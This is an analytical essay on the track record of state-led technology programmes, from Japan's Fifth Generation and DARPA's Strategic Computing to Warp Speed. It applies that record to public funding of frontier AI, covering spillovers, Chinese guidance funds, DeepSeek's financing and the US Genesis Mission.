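
The Fifth Generation alarmed American politicians. Partly in response, the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency spent an extra $1 billion over ten years on chips, new types of computer and AI software, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA meant to combine these in a machine that could see, hear, speak and think.

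The programme's two founders disagreed about how to reach its goal. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop the underlying technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed to sell the programme to Congress, so he promised three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy plan battles. Neither approach prevailed, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

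The pilot's assistant was meant to combine five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In a 1988 demonstration, the software coped with a stuck fuel valve and gave advice on evading attack, but it took 180 minutes to do the calculations for a 30-minute flight, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*. This speed did not put the project behind schedule, because the planners were counting on faster computers. Those computers did arrive, but the Air Force never got a finished assistant.

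DARPA also cancelled the self-driving vehicle because no program could reliably interpret its camera images. But the navy got two useful planning systems, and speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. Some people say that in the Gulf War of 1991, a program for planning military transport repaid all the AI spending. Roland and Shiman report this claim without testing it.

DARPA coped better than MITI with the move to general-purpose hardware. It too had bought specialised AI computers just as researchers were turning to ordinary workstations, but it soon switched. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, moved support from expert systems to new types of computer. By the early 1990s DARPA was pursuing high-performance computing and had quietly dropped machine intelligence as a goal. This kept it from spending more money on a dead end, but also made the programme very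 hard to judge.

John Alic, reviewing the book in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), thought it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because its aims were so varied and military technology takes so long to mature. That is fair, but there was little evidence of commercial success. Thinking Machines, which made the programme's best-known computer, sold 90 per cent of its machines to federal agencies and defence contractors before it went bankrupt.

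Roland and Shiman explain the outcome by comparing Strategic Computing with the Apollo Moon programme. Apollo's engineers had to make millions of parts work together, but they either had the parts already or could see how to make them. If one part fell behind, more money and people could usually bring it back on schedule. Strategic Computing, however, depended on parts that nobody had invented. Its managers could not schedule the invention of computer vision, and the vehicle was no use without it.

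### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in November 1962, had the opposite problem. Its engineers succeeded, but hardly any airlines wanted it. No airliner had ever cruised at twice the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers at that speed from 1976 to 2003.

The agreement committed the two governments to share the work, spending and sales income equally. It set no maximum cost and did not provide for reviewing or cancelling the project, according to San José State University. Development was then estimated to cost £150–170 million. By February 1967 the estimate was £450 million, plus £50 million for contingencies, the aviation minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1967).

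Inflation explains only part of this increase. In June 1969 the government put the estimated cost at £730 million, or £480 million in 1962 prices (Hansard, 1969). Pay and price rises accounted for £210 million of the difference, and a devaluation of the pound for another £40 million. In real terms, the expected cost had roughly tripled in less than seven years.

By March 1975 the estimated cost was £1,096 million. The two governments had already spent £853 million, according to Hansard (1975), leaving about £243 million. A minister could reasonably have argued for finishing, because cancelling would not recover the £853 million. This argument gets stronger every year a project continues, so a government needs early opportunities to cancel, while most of the money is still unspent.

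In 1967 another MP had asked the aviation minister what each aircraft would cost if sales reached 50, 100 or 300. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. Dividing the 1975 estimate among them gives about £78 million of development cost per aircraft. Concorde made operating profits for most of its working life, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1962*, but only because the two governments had paid the entire development cost. The US government also funded a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971, before a prototype had flown.

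### The atomic bomb and the Covid vaccines

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of successful pioneering by a state. It had cost nearly $2 billion by 1946, about 0.3 per cent of American output in 1943 to 1945, and it produced a working bomb in about three years. Physicists already had good reason to think a bomb was possible, but nobody knew how to make enough of the right material or how to set it off.

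The project's leaders therefore paid for several methods at once. They built plants to enrich uranium in three ways and reactors to make plutonium, and they worked on two bomb designs. The gun design fired two pieces of material together, and the other used explosives to squeeze a ball of it. In July 1944 measurements showed that the gun design would not work with plutonium. The scientists dropped the plutonium gun and reorganised their laboratory around the other design, which they tested successfully a year later. If they had backed only the plutonium gun, they would have had no bomb in 1945.

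Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, worked in a similar way but left the research to companies. Officials backed six vaccines that used three technologies. One was messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making part of the virus. No regulator had yet licensed a vaccine of that kind. The programme committed more than $10 billion in 2020. It paid for some of the trials and for factories to start production before anyone knew which vaccines worked.

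Operation Warp Speed also promised to buy the vaccines. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but in July 2020 it won a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if its vaccine was approved and delivered. Moderna received money for its trials as well as an order. Regulators authorised both vaccines that December. Of the other four vaccines in the programme, only two were later authorised in the United States. The programme fell well short of its aim of 300 million doses by January 2021, but even a few months' delay would have cost far more than the two vaccines that Americans never used.

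### What the successful programmes had in common

| Programme | Aim | Cost | Was the route known? | Routes tried | Customer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, 1976–1980 | Catch up with IBM in chips | 73 billion yen | Largely | Several, in rival firms' laboratories | The participating firms | Japan led the world chip market in the 1980s |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1993 | Computers that reason | 54 billion yen | No | One main route | None lined up | Working prototypes that did not sell |
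| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence | $1 billion | No | Several types of computer, but mainly expert systems for reasoning | The armed forces | Some useful systems, but no intelligent machine |
| Concorde, from 1962 | A supersonic airliner | About £1.1 billion | Partly | One | Airlines | 14 aircraft in service |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | An atomic bomb | $2 billion | The physics, but not the production method | Several | The US military | A working bomb in three years |
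| Operation Warp Speed, from 2020 | A Covid-19 vaccine | Over $10 billion | Partly | Six vaccines, three technologies | The US government | Two vaccines within a year |

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed are strong evidence against the claim that states can never pioneer. In both cases, people could also check whether the programme had met its goal. A test shows whether a bomb explodes, and a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers shows whether a vaccine prevents disease. This largely removes the measurement problem that Branstetter and Li describe.

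But a goal can be easy to check and still be the wrong one. Concorde reached its speed, and the Fifth Generation met its technical targets, but neither result showed whether anyone would buy the product. A government can set the goal more safely when it will use the product itself, because it knows what it needs and can decide to accept a high price. The US Army, for example, did not need a market for the bomb. Being the customer is still not enough to ensure success. DARPA had willing military users but could not give them a pilot's assistant.

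Trying several routes is worth the expense when nobody can tell which will work. Suppose that each of six vaccines had a one-in-three chance and that their fortunes were independent. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91

Real vaccines are not fully independent because they can share a weakness, so it helped to use three technologies. The same calculation is much less reassuring about the Fifth Generation, because ten more laboratories working on logic programming would mostly have failed together.

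Apollo is an exception. NASA could compare three ways of reaching the Moon on paper, and choose one in 1962, because the physics was well understood. Chessen and Martell propose an AI programme modelled on Apollo, yet they also want it to fund alternatives to today's main technical approach, in case China finds a better one. That is a sensible precaution, but in this respect their programme would be more like the Manhattan Project, which they reject as a model.

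Pursuing several approaches at once saves money only if someone stops the bad ones. The Manhattan Project dropped its plutonium gun design within weeks of an unfavourable measurement. Pfizer's contract made stopping almost automatic, since the government owed nothing for a vaccine that failed, while the Concorde agreement made stopping as hard as possible. Japan's Fifth Generation computing project had a fixed ten-year plan and mostly temporary staff, and Haridi and Sundström point out that these constraints made it hard to produce both good science and products for industry.

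War and the pandemic also helped by making delay so dangerous that officials could justify paying for failures, and by bringing in many of the best people. In normal times, a government would find it harder to justify buying two vaccines that nobody used. The underlying science was also further along than in the two computing projects. Physicists had discovered fission before the war, and researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades before 2020. The record therefore supports a narrower version of Naughton's premise, that governments have struggled to pioneer when success depended on an unpredictable discovery, though they have managed it when scientists already knew roughly that the goal was possible.

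### Why a list of inventions cannot give the odds

Six famous programmes cannot show how often state pioneering works, and a larger set of cases may not either. Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher, compiled a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, including the car, the laser and the electronic computer. A later study of the list found that 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28 per cent, were first developed under US government control, meaning that the government could make at least half of the important decisions about their development and use. The totals include fractions because some inventions had several developers, so the computer counts as one-third government-controlled.

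The share was higher during the world wars and the Cold War (35 per cent) than in peacetime (19 per cent), and higher for technologies that would cost billions of dollars at today's scale (38 per cent) than for cheaper ones (24 per cent). These differences are plausible, but they rest on very few technologies. The 38 per cent is three out of eight, so reclassifying one would move the figure to 25 or 50 per cent. The list also leaves out some obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

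None of these figures measures the chance that a state programme will succeed, because the list includes only technologies that worked, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Suppose that governments developed 8 of 28 successful technologies. Their success rate would be half if they had started 16 programmes but only 2 per cent if they had started 400, and the list would look the same in both cases.

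The relation between the two figures is

P(success | state) = P(state | success) × P(success) ÷ P(state)

The 28 per cent is the first term on the right, the share of successes that were state-controlled. To calculate a state programme's chance of success, we also need the share of all attempts that succeed and the share that states control. Suppose 5 per cent of all attempts succeed. If states control a tenth of attempts, their success rate is 14 per cent, well above average. If they control half, it is 2.8 per cent, well below average. Nobody has counted the attempts, so the 28 per cent is consistent with governments being either good or bad at pioneering.

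The study was designed to forecast whether the US government would control the first artificial general intelligence, assuming that somebody builds one. A list of successes is a reasonable starting point for that question. It would be a mistake to use the 28 per cent as p in the test of whether a gamble pays, and the study does not do so.

A proper estimate of how often state programmes succeed would need a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew their results. The closest these histories come to a success rate is Roland and Shiman's remark that perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's attempts fail. That figure is a rough impression, and DARPA deliberately takes on risky work, where one large success can make up for several failures.

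Governments have little incentive to keep such a list. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed that DARPA had dropped machine intelligence in favour of high-performance computing, but Congress did not ask why. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review whenever it funds a project on this scale. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing but withdrew the funding before they finished, because its new computing director thought a favourable account would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies.

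## Whether spillovers justify public money for frontier AI

History gives no usable figure for the chance that a public frontier AI project would succeed, so its supporters have to rely mainly on how large the benefits could be. Their strongest argument runs as follows:

1. AI is a general purpose technology.
2. The companies that develop it keep only a small part of its value.
3. Investors care only about the part they can keep, so they invest too little.
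4. Government should therefore pay for more frontier AI.

AI is probably a general purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses in many industries, and depends for its value on changes in other technologies, according to *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (Ding, 2022). Ding thought in 2022 that it was too early to compare AI with electricity. AI's range of uses has grown a great deal since then, but Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, still describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as "early and mixed".

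Pack and Saggi, whom Naughton quotes on this ideal of industrial policy, call the discovery of such a technology "a rare event". This is usually a reason for governments to be cautious, because most of the sectors they back won't be based on one. That concern matters less for AI, which already exists. But a government that starts funding AI now can't count its discovery as part of the return. It would buy faster improvement or wider use, which is worth less than AI as a whole.

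### How much of the value developers keep

Innovators have historically kept only about 3 per cent of the total benefit of major technologies, according to a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Stanford HAI cites. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and creates a total value of V, of which the developer keeps a share s. The developer makes a profit only if

s × V > $1 billion

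but the world gains whenever V is more than $1 billion. If s is 3 per cent, V has to exceed about $33 billion before the developer will go ahead. A model worth $20 billion would be good for the world, but no company would build it without a subsidy.

Users seem to get much more from AI than they pay for. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average among users was $125, but the median was only $11.40, so a minority accounted for most of the value. Across 115 million users, the average comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's annual revenue was then about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion, including sales outside the United States.

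This is good evidence of spillovers but much weaker evidence for a subsidy. The survey measured what people would lose if all their AI tools disappeared. A frontier subsidy would only give them a somewhat better model, or the same model a few months sooner. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters might not pay anything for that, while a biologist might pay a lot. Nordhaus's 3 per cent is an average for past innovations, and AI developers may keep a larger or smaller share of the value they create.

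### Whether investors spend too little

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 and spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

Venture capital has moved the same way. Global venture funding reached a record $510B in the first half, which Riley (2026) attributes to the AI boom in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*. In the third quarter, AI took almost two thirds of all venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). These totals overlap, and some of the capital spending is unrelated to AI, so adding them up would be wrong.

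Investors can spend large sums and still spend less than would be best for society. But companies can also spend too much. If two companies each spend $10 billion on nearly identical models, the second model adds little for users but may win its owner half the market. Economists call this business stealing. It leads companies to invest more than is best for society, while spillovers have the opposite effect, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger in AI.

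Investors may also be too optimistic. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that they are watching closely for the companies' AI spending to start generating returns. If returns disappoint, shareholders will have paid for a benefit to the public, and a subsidy would mainly have spared them the loss.

A lack of money isn't always what holds companies back, either. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. When capacity is short, government purchases partly just raise the price or take capacity from other buyers.

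Government would also have to spend a great deal to make a difference. A programme of $10 billion a year would add about 1.4 per cent to the four companies' capital spending. Even an Apollo-scale effort of $100 billion a year would add only about 14 per cent. Public money would probably achieve more by funding work that companies avoid, such as technical approaches that cannot lead to a product for many years.

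### Countries with and without leading developers

Most of this investment goes to one country. The table combines the private figures with figures that Stanford HAI gives for public spending.

| Country | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | AI companies funded for the first time, 2025 | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 |
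| China | $12.4 billion | 161 | About $184 billion from guidance funds, 2000–2023 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 172 | $1.6 billion in contracts, 2013–2024 |
| France | $4.4 billion | 84 | $320 million in contracts, 2013–2024 |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | 92 | $505 million in contracts, 2013–2024 |

American investors put about 14 times as much into AI companies in one year as the federal government spent on AI contracts and grants in twelve years, so a shortage of private money is a poor reason for the United States to subsidise frontier AI. The public figures measure different things and give only a rough idea of scale. The private figures leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own earnings.

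British and German investors spend far less on frontier AI than American ones, but this is a weak argument for a subsidy because spillovers cross borders. Suppose a $10 billion project creates benefits worth $100 billion worldwide, and each country's share matches its share of the world economy. A country with 3 per cent of the world economy would pay $10 billion and get $3 billion back. It would do better to let someone else build the model and then buy access to it. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would gain $25 billion, but American investors are already paying for such projects.

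The spillover argument is strongest when many countries share a project's cost. It works for a small country acting alone only if much of the benefit stays near the laboratory.

### Adoption and invention

Ding argues that countries gain from a general purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the economy. A company that develops general AI software lacks much of the data and equipment that other industries need to use it. Ding therefore thinks governments should favour open exchange of information, links with many user industries, and civilian demand, which is almost the opposite of building up a few national champions to become self-sufficient.

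A country can use AI widely without having invented it. The United States leads in investment and model development but ranks 24th in the use of generative AI, at 28.3 per cent of the population, according to a Stanford HAI report. Singapore is at 61 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 54. Another survey in the same report puts use among American adults at 56 per cent, so the size of the gap depends on the measure.

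Public money is easier to justify for AI skills and common technical standards than for paying companies to buy AI. Studies report productivity gains from AI of about 14 to 15 per cent in customer support and 26 per cent in software development, and companies keep much of the benefit. But a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, and common standards help everyone. Naughton's definition of industrial policy excludes education, so someone who accepts his whole critique could still support spending on AI skills.

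The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese manufacturing. In 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described "interlocking innovation flywheels", in which progress in one industry speeds up progress in the next. BYD moved from mobile phone batteries to car batteries. Electric cars then helped improve lidar, which other autonomous machines also use. If know-how builds up among producers in this way, a country that only uses AI could miss much of the benefit.

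The Commission shows that one industry followed another and drew on its skills, but not how much slower the second would have grown without the first. Schindowski and colleagues describe how Chinese officials try to strengthen such links, for example by matching suppliers with buyers, but say that they do not evaluate the effects. The officials are partly trying to increase adoption and so correct a "diffusion deficit", meaning that new technology spreads too slowly through the Chinese economy.

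The Commission cites one measured spillover. Chinese carmakers that formed joint ventures with foreign companies also improved the cars they made independently, by as much as 12.7 per cent in quality surveys between 2007 and 2014. Similarly, Tesla worked with the Chinese company LK Group on a machine that casts a car frame in one piece, and LK Group reportedly shared the technology with Tesla's Chinese competitors. In both cases the knowledge came from established foreign companies, so these examples support attracting skilled companies more than they support publicly funding the development of new technology.

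A frontier AI laboratory would probably also help the local economy, since engineers leave to start companies or take jobs nearby. But the local share of the benefit is likely to be smaller in AI than in manufacturing, because a car factory needs many of its suppliers nearby, whereas a company in Lisbon can use a Californian model the day it is released.

### What markets may undersupply

Even if companies build enough frontier models, they may spend too little on work that mainly benefits others, such as safety research. A method that prevents dangerous behaviour helps every developer and people who never use AI, but the company that discovers it can charge few of them. Researchers can do much of this work on freely available models. Some problems may appear only in the most capable models, and studying them requires access to such a model, but a government can get that access by contract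 or by law without building its own.

Independent testing is needed because developers have an interest in the results of their own tests, and customers cannot easily repeat them. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays critical of government support for the AI industry, Matt Davies warned that Britain's AI Safety Institute could end up providing voluntary services to large companies. This could happen if companies can decide what the testers see. The remedy is to give testers a legal right of access and enough money to hire good staff. A government AI model would not help and could do harm, because the government would then be testing competitors of its own product.

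Companies may also spend too little on security because part of the loss from a theft falls on others. If a spy steals a model, its developer loses some business, but the country may lose a military advantage and criminals may gain a dangerous tool. Government can set security standards for private laboratories and pay part of the cost of meeting them. Aschenbrenner doubted that this would be enough against Chinese spies. If he was right, security is a reason for the United States to run a project itself. That reason doesn't apply to a country without a frontier developer, because it has no model to protect.

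Markets supply some open scientific tools. Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, software for building AI models, because wide use helped them too. They have less reason to pay for tools that only a few scientists need. Academics may also lack computing power, which the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource tried to provide by combining government supercomputers with resources donated by companies. The AI Now Institute objects that such arrangements lead users and revenue back to the same companies. This criticism is fair, but it supports more public computing, and most scientific tools do not need a frontier model.

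### Access for countries that could be cut off

Governments may also want their own AI because they fear losing access to someone else's. Hosting a developer does not guarantee access. Britain had a leading developer in DeepMind until Google bought it, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, has asked whether there is a case for reversing the sale.

A country can protect its access to downloadable technology for less money, as a cut-off in 2020 shows. Docker, an American company whose software many cloud services rely on, banned companies on a US government blacklist from some of its services. Early Chinese reports predicted serious disruption, because Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all ran services built with Docker. But according to Ding, most developers used the open-source version, which the ban did not affect. An AI company can likewise stop serving a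 foreign customer overnight, but it cannot take back a model the customer has already downloaded.

A frontier model of one's own is therefore insurance only against the loss that a downloaded model would not cover. Suppose that losing foreign AI would cost a country $50 billion a year, and that running an open model on its own computers would avoid $40 billion of this. Its own frontier model would save at most another $10 billion. If the chance of being cut off in any year is 5 per cent, that protection is worth

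0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion a year

By comparison, Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025. The calculation looks very different for China, which has already lost access to some advanced chips and can reasonably expect more restrictions. It also changes if open models fall far behind the frontier, or if an army needs the best model available and does not trust any foreign supplier. Military need is the best reason for a country to build its own model, but it is not an economic reason.

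India and Japan have taken the cheaper step of setting up public computing centres for AI, so that their developers would not have to depend on American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. India's centre is tiny by those companies' standards, but it offers start-ups a discount on computing, which is scarce. A country with such a centre is still vulnerable if it imports its chips.

A country can also protect itself by making something its supplier needs. In 2020 Xi Jinping called for foreign supply chains to depend more on China, so that other countries would hesitate to cut it off. Few smaller countries have such leverage, but the Netherlands does because of ASML.

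## What state money for AI has bought so far

China has the longest record of state support for AI. In July 2017 the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that the plan created no new way to fund this goal. Officials instead directed government venture funds towards AI. Governments across China already had such funds, and founded an average of 238 more a year between 2013 and 2018.

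Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, when American companies received 38 per cent. The plan appeared halfway through 2017, so it can't explain the whole increase, and much of the money came from private and foreign investors.

At that time Chinese leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. By that standard China did well, and three of its companies, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, came to dominate the world market for facial recognition. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became obvious that Chinese developers had fallen behind in general language models despite years of heavy investment. Singer and Sheehan say policymakers had not yet seen the potential of such models when they wrote the plan. This supports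 Naughton's doubts about official foresight, because the planners had picked the right technology but missed its most important branch.

Some state-funded researchers were already building very large AI models in 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry helped to found in 2018, announced a model called Wu Dao 2.0 that June. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Two months earlier, Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, had presented PanGu-α, which had up to 200 billion parameters and was trained on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips.

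Neither model became a widely used public product. Wu Dao's parameter count also made it look more impressive than it was, because the model used only a small share of its parameters for each word, whereas GPT-3 used all of them. Like the engineers of Japan's Fifth Generation project, the laboratories met an impressive technical target but had no customers for the result.

Their more lasting contribution may have been people. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, also co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he founded Moonshot AI. Both companies are now among China's leading AI developers. That looks like a spillover, although both men already had strong academic careers and might have started their companies anyway.

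### The national AI funds and the "Hundred Model War"

After 2022 the state became the main source of money for young Chinese AI companies, partly because other investors had left. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20 per cent in 2023. American restrictions drove some of these investors out, and so did Chinese regulators, who cracked down on the country's technology companies in 2021 and made it harder for start-ups to list in New York. By 2024 state-owned investors supplied most of the new money going into venture funds. Some of the state's spending on AI therefore replaced private money that its own policies had driven away, so that part was not extra investment.

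Nearly a quarter of the money that guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies. Little of it could have paid for frontier language models, because no one in China was building them for most of that period.

Two newer funds are more relevant. In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for young companies working on anything from chips and data to self-driving cars. Less than a year later, the planning agency and the finance ministry launched a 100-billion-yuan venture fund for AI and other priority technologies, which they hope will attract a trillion yuan in regional and private money over its lifetime. Its regional branches have signed just over 25 deals. It is too early to say whether either fund invests well. Neither is big by the industry's standards. The AI fund equals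 about 1 per cent of what four American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Frontier AI needs patient investors, and the Chinese funds are less patient than they look. The central government can wait 15 or 20 years for a return, but it passes the money to regional funds, which pass it on to smaller funds, usually run by private managers. Local officials change jobs every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private managers protect themselves with a clause, found in more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture deals, that makes the company buy back their shares if it misses a target, such as a stock market listing date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable for the payment, which is a good reason to copy a model that already works.

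By the middle of 2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 per cent of the world's total, and Wang describes many of the newcomers' models as nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called this "Hundred Model War" a significant waste of computing power. Li would benefit from having fewer competitors, but there is other evidence of waste. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. This is especially wasteful in a country short of advanced chips, because chips scattered among many data centres cannot easily train one large model.

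The competition also had benefits. The price developers pay to use a Chinese model fell by more than 90 per cent. Model use on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) in the first half of 2025, almost five times as much as in all of 2024. Wang expects AI to follow electric cars, where about 500 companies started, 400 closed, and the survivors were very hard to beat abroad. AI companies do at least seem to be closing, as roughly 80,000 have dissolved or deregistered in two years.

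Wang concludes that the system is bad at earning returns and remarkably good at industrialising a technology. The first claim is convincing. Judging the second would require knowing how fast AI would have spread in China with less state money. Prices for a given quality of model also fell steeply in other countries.

### DeepSeek and the other leading developers

The Chinese government does not try to build its best AI models itself. *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) finds that it prefers to keep state-owned companies in heavy, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries and to leave fast-moving ones, including AI, to private firms. It steers those firms with incentives, official designations and political oversight, and sometimes with a small shareholding that gives it a say in decisions.

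DeepSeek, the private firm that did most to restore China's reputation, had taken no money from the guidance funds. Until 2026 it was funded entirely by the profits of High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Singer and Sheehan write that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, put Chinese models at the global frontier and that China's leaders seemed surprised. A few weeks after the release, Naughton accurately described the company as an independent private firm that benefited from the state's investment in people.

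In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan from investors, its first outside money. Li (2026) reports in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the deal valued it at more than $50 billion and made it China's most valuable AI start-up. Liang, its founder, put in 20 billion yuan and kept control. He repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The expected outside backers included the internet company Tencent, with around 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL, with around 5 billion. CATL is private, but it grew under rules that kept foreign batteries out of Chinese cars, so a little of the money from an earlier industrial policy has reached AI.

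State-owned investors joined the next round, later in 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of them as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records give an idea of how much they own. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the investors in this round hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a partnership. The state-owned phone company China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's money, as did an entity under Citic Securities, a broker with a state-owned parent. Each therefore has an indirect stake of

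0.077 × 17.3% ≈ 1.3%

If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, as earlier reports suggested, each of them paid about 8 billion yuan. The state's total share is larger than these two stakes, because China Telecom, another state-owned company, also took part, and some of the other funds in the partnership may contain state money. It is still small compared with the founder's share. More importantly, the money came well over a year after R1, so it can't have caused the success that attracted it, though it may help pay for DeepSeek's next models.

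Other leading developers have had more direct help. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state funds in Hangzhou, and funds belonging to Zhuhai and Chengdu soon invested too. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for their models out of their own profits. All of them have benefited from a home market that regulation and censorship largely close to Western competitors. This protection costs the Chinese budget nothing and is the hardest kind of support to quantify. Direct state money has ranged from nothing in DeepSeek's first years to a substantial share of Zhipu's funding, and indirect support probably mattered more to most of these developers.

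By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, but Chinese models do better on measures of use. In February 2026 they processed more tokens than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In March Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up about 41 per cent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both measures favour cheap or free models, and neither includes people who use ChatGPT directly.

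China is arguably already "a global leader" in AI, which was the 2017 plan's only goal for 2030. Officials' funding choices under the plan probably contributed less to this than the universities and the protected market did.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme, the Genesis Mission, is for scientists. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, in charge. By July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies were contributing, and the total commitment had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies want to use AI on problems including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapon components.

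Scientists sent the Department of Energy more than 5,000 proposals, and it had chosen 297 projects by October (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The first-phase grants are less than $1 million each and last six to nine months. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, thinks that is only enough to show "the inkling of a good idea". The second-phase projects are larger. In October, the department gave twelve of them a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

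Technology companies have also promised large contributions. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Nvidia's share is $1 billion in computing, staff and expertise over five years. Microsoft promised $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Such credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they get scientists used to the companies' products.

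It is less clear how much of the public money is new. The department labelled $320 million of spending as Genesis funding in December 2025, but Lockwood notes that some of it went to programmes older than the mission, including $79 million for a long-running scientific computing scheme. Lockwood also believes the department took the next $293 million from its own offices' research budgets, then invited those offices to compete for it. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* also says that most of this early money came from the department's regular budget. In a November interview, Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The criticisms concern only the first $613 million of the $5 billion. But if they are right, the mission has so far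 added the difference in value between its AI projects and the research the same money would otherwise have funded, which could be much less than the headline figure.

The mission can use the department's supercomputers, which together provide more than 4,000 exaflops on about 230 megawatts of electricity, according to the slides *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). That figure is for low-precision calculations, which suit AI but not many physics simulations, and the machines have other users. Two of the new ones, Lux and Equinox, have about 10,000 AI chips each. Nvidia said in October 2025 that a third, Solstice, would have 100,000, enough for serious work on large models.

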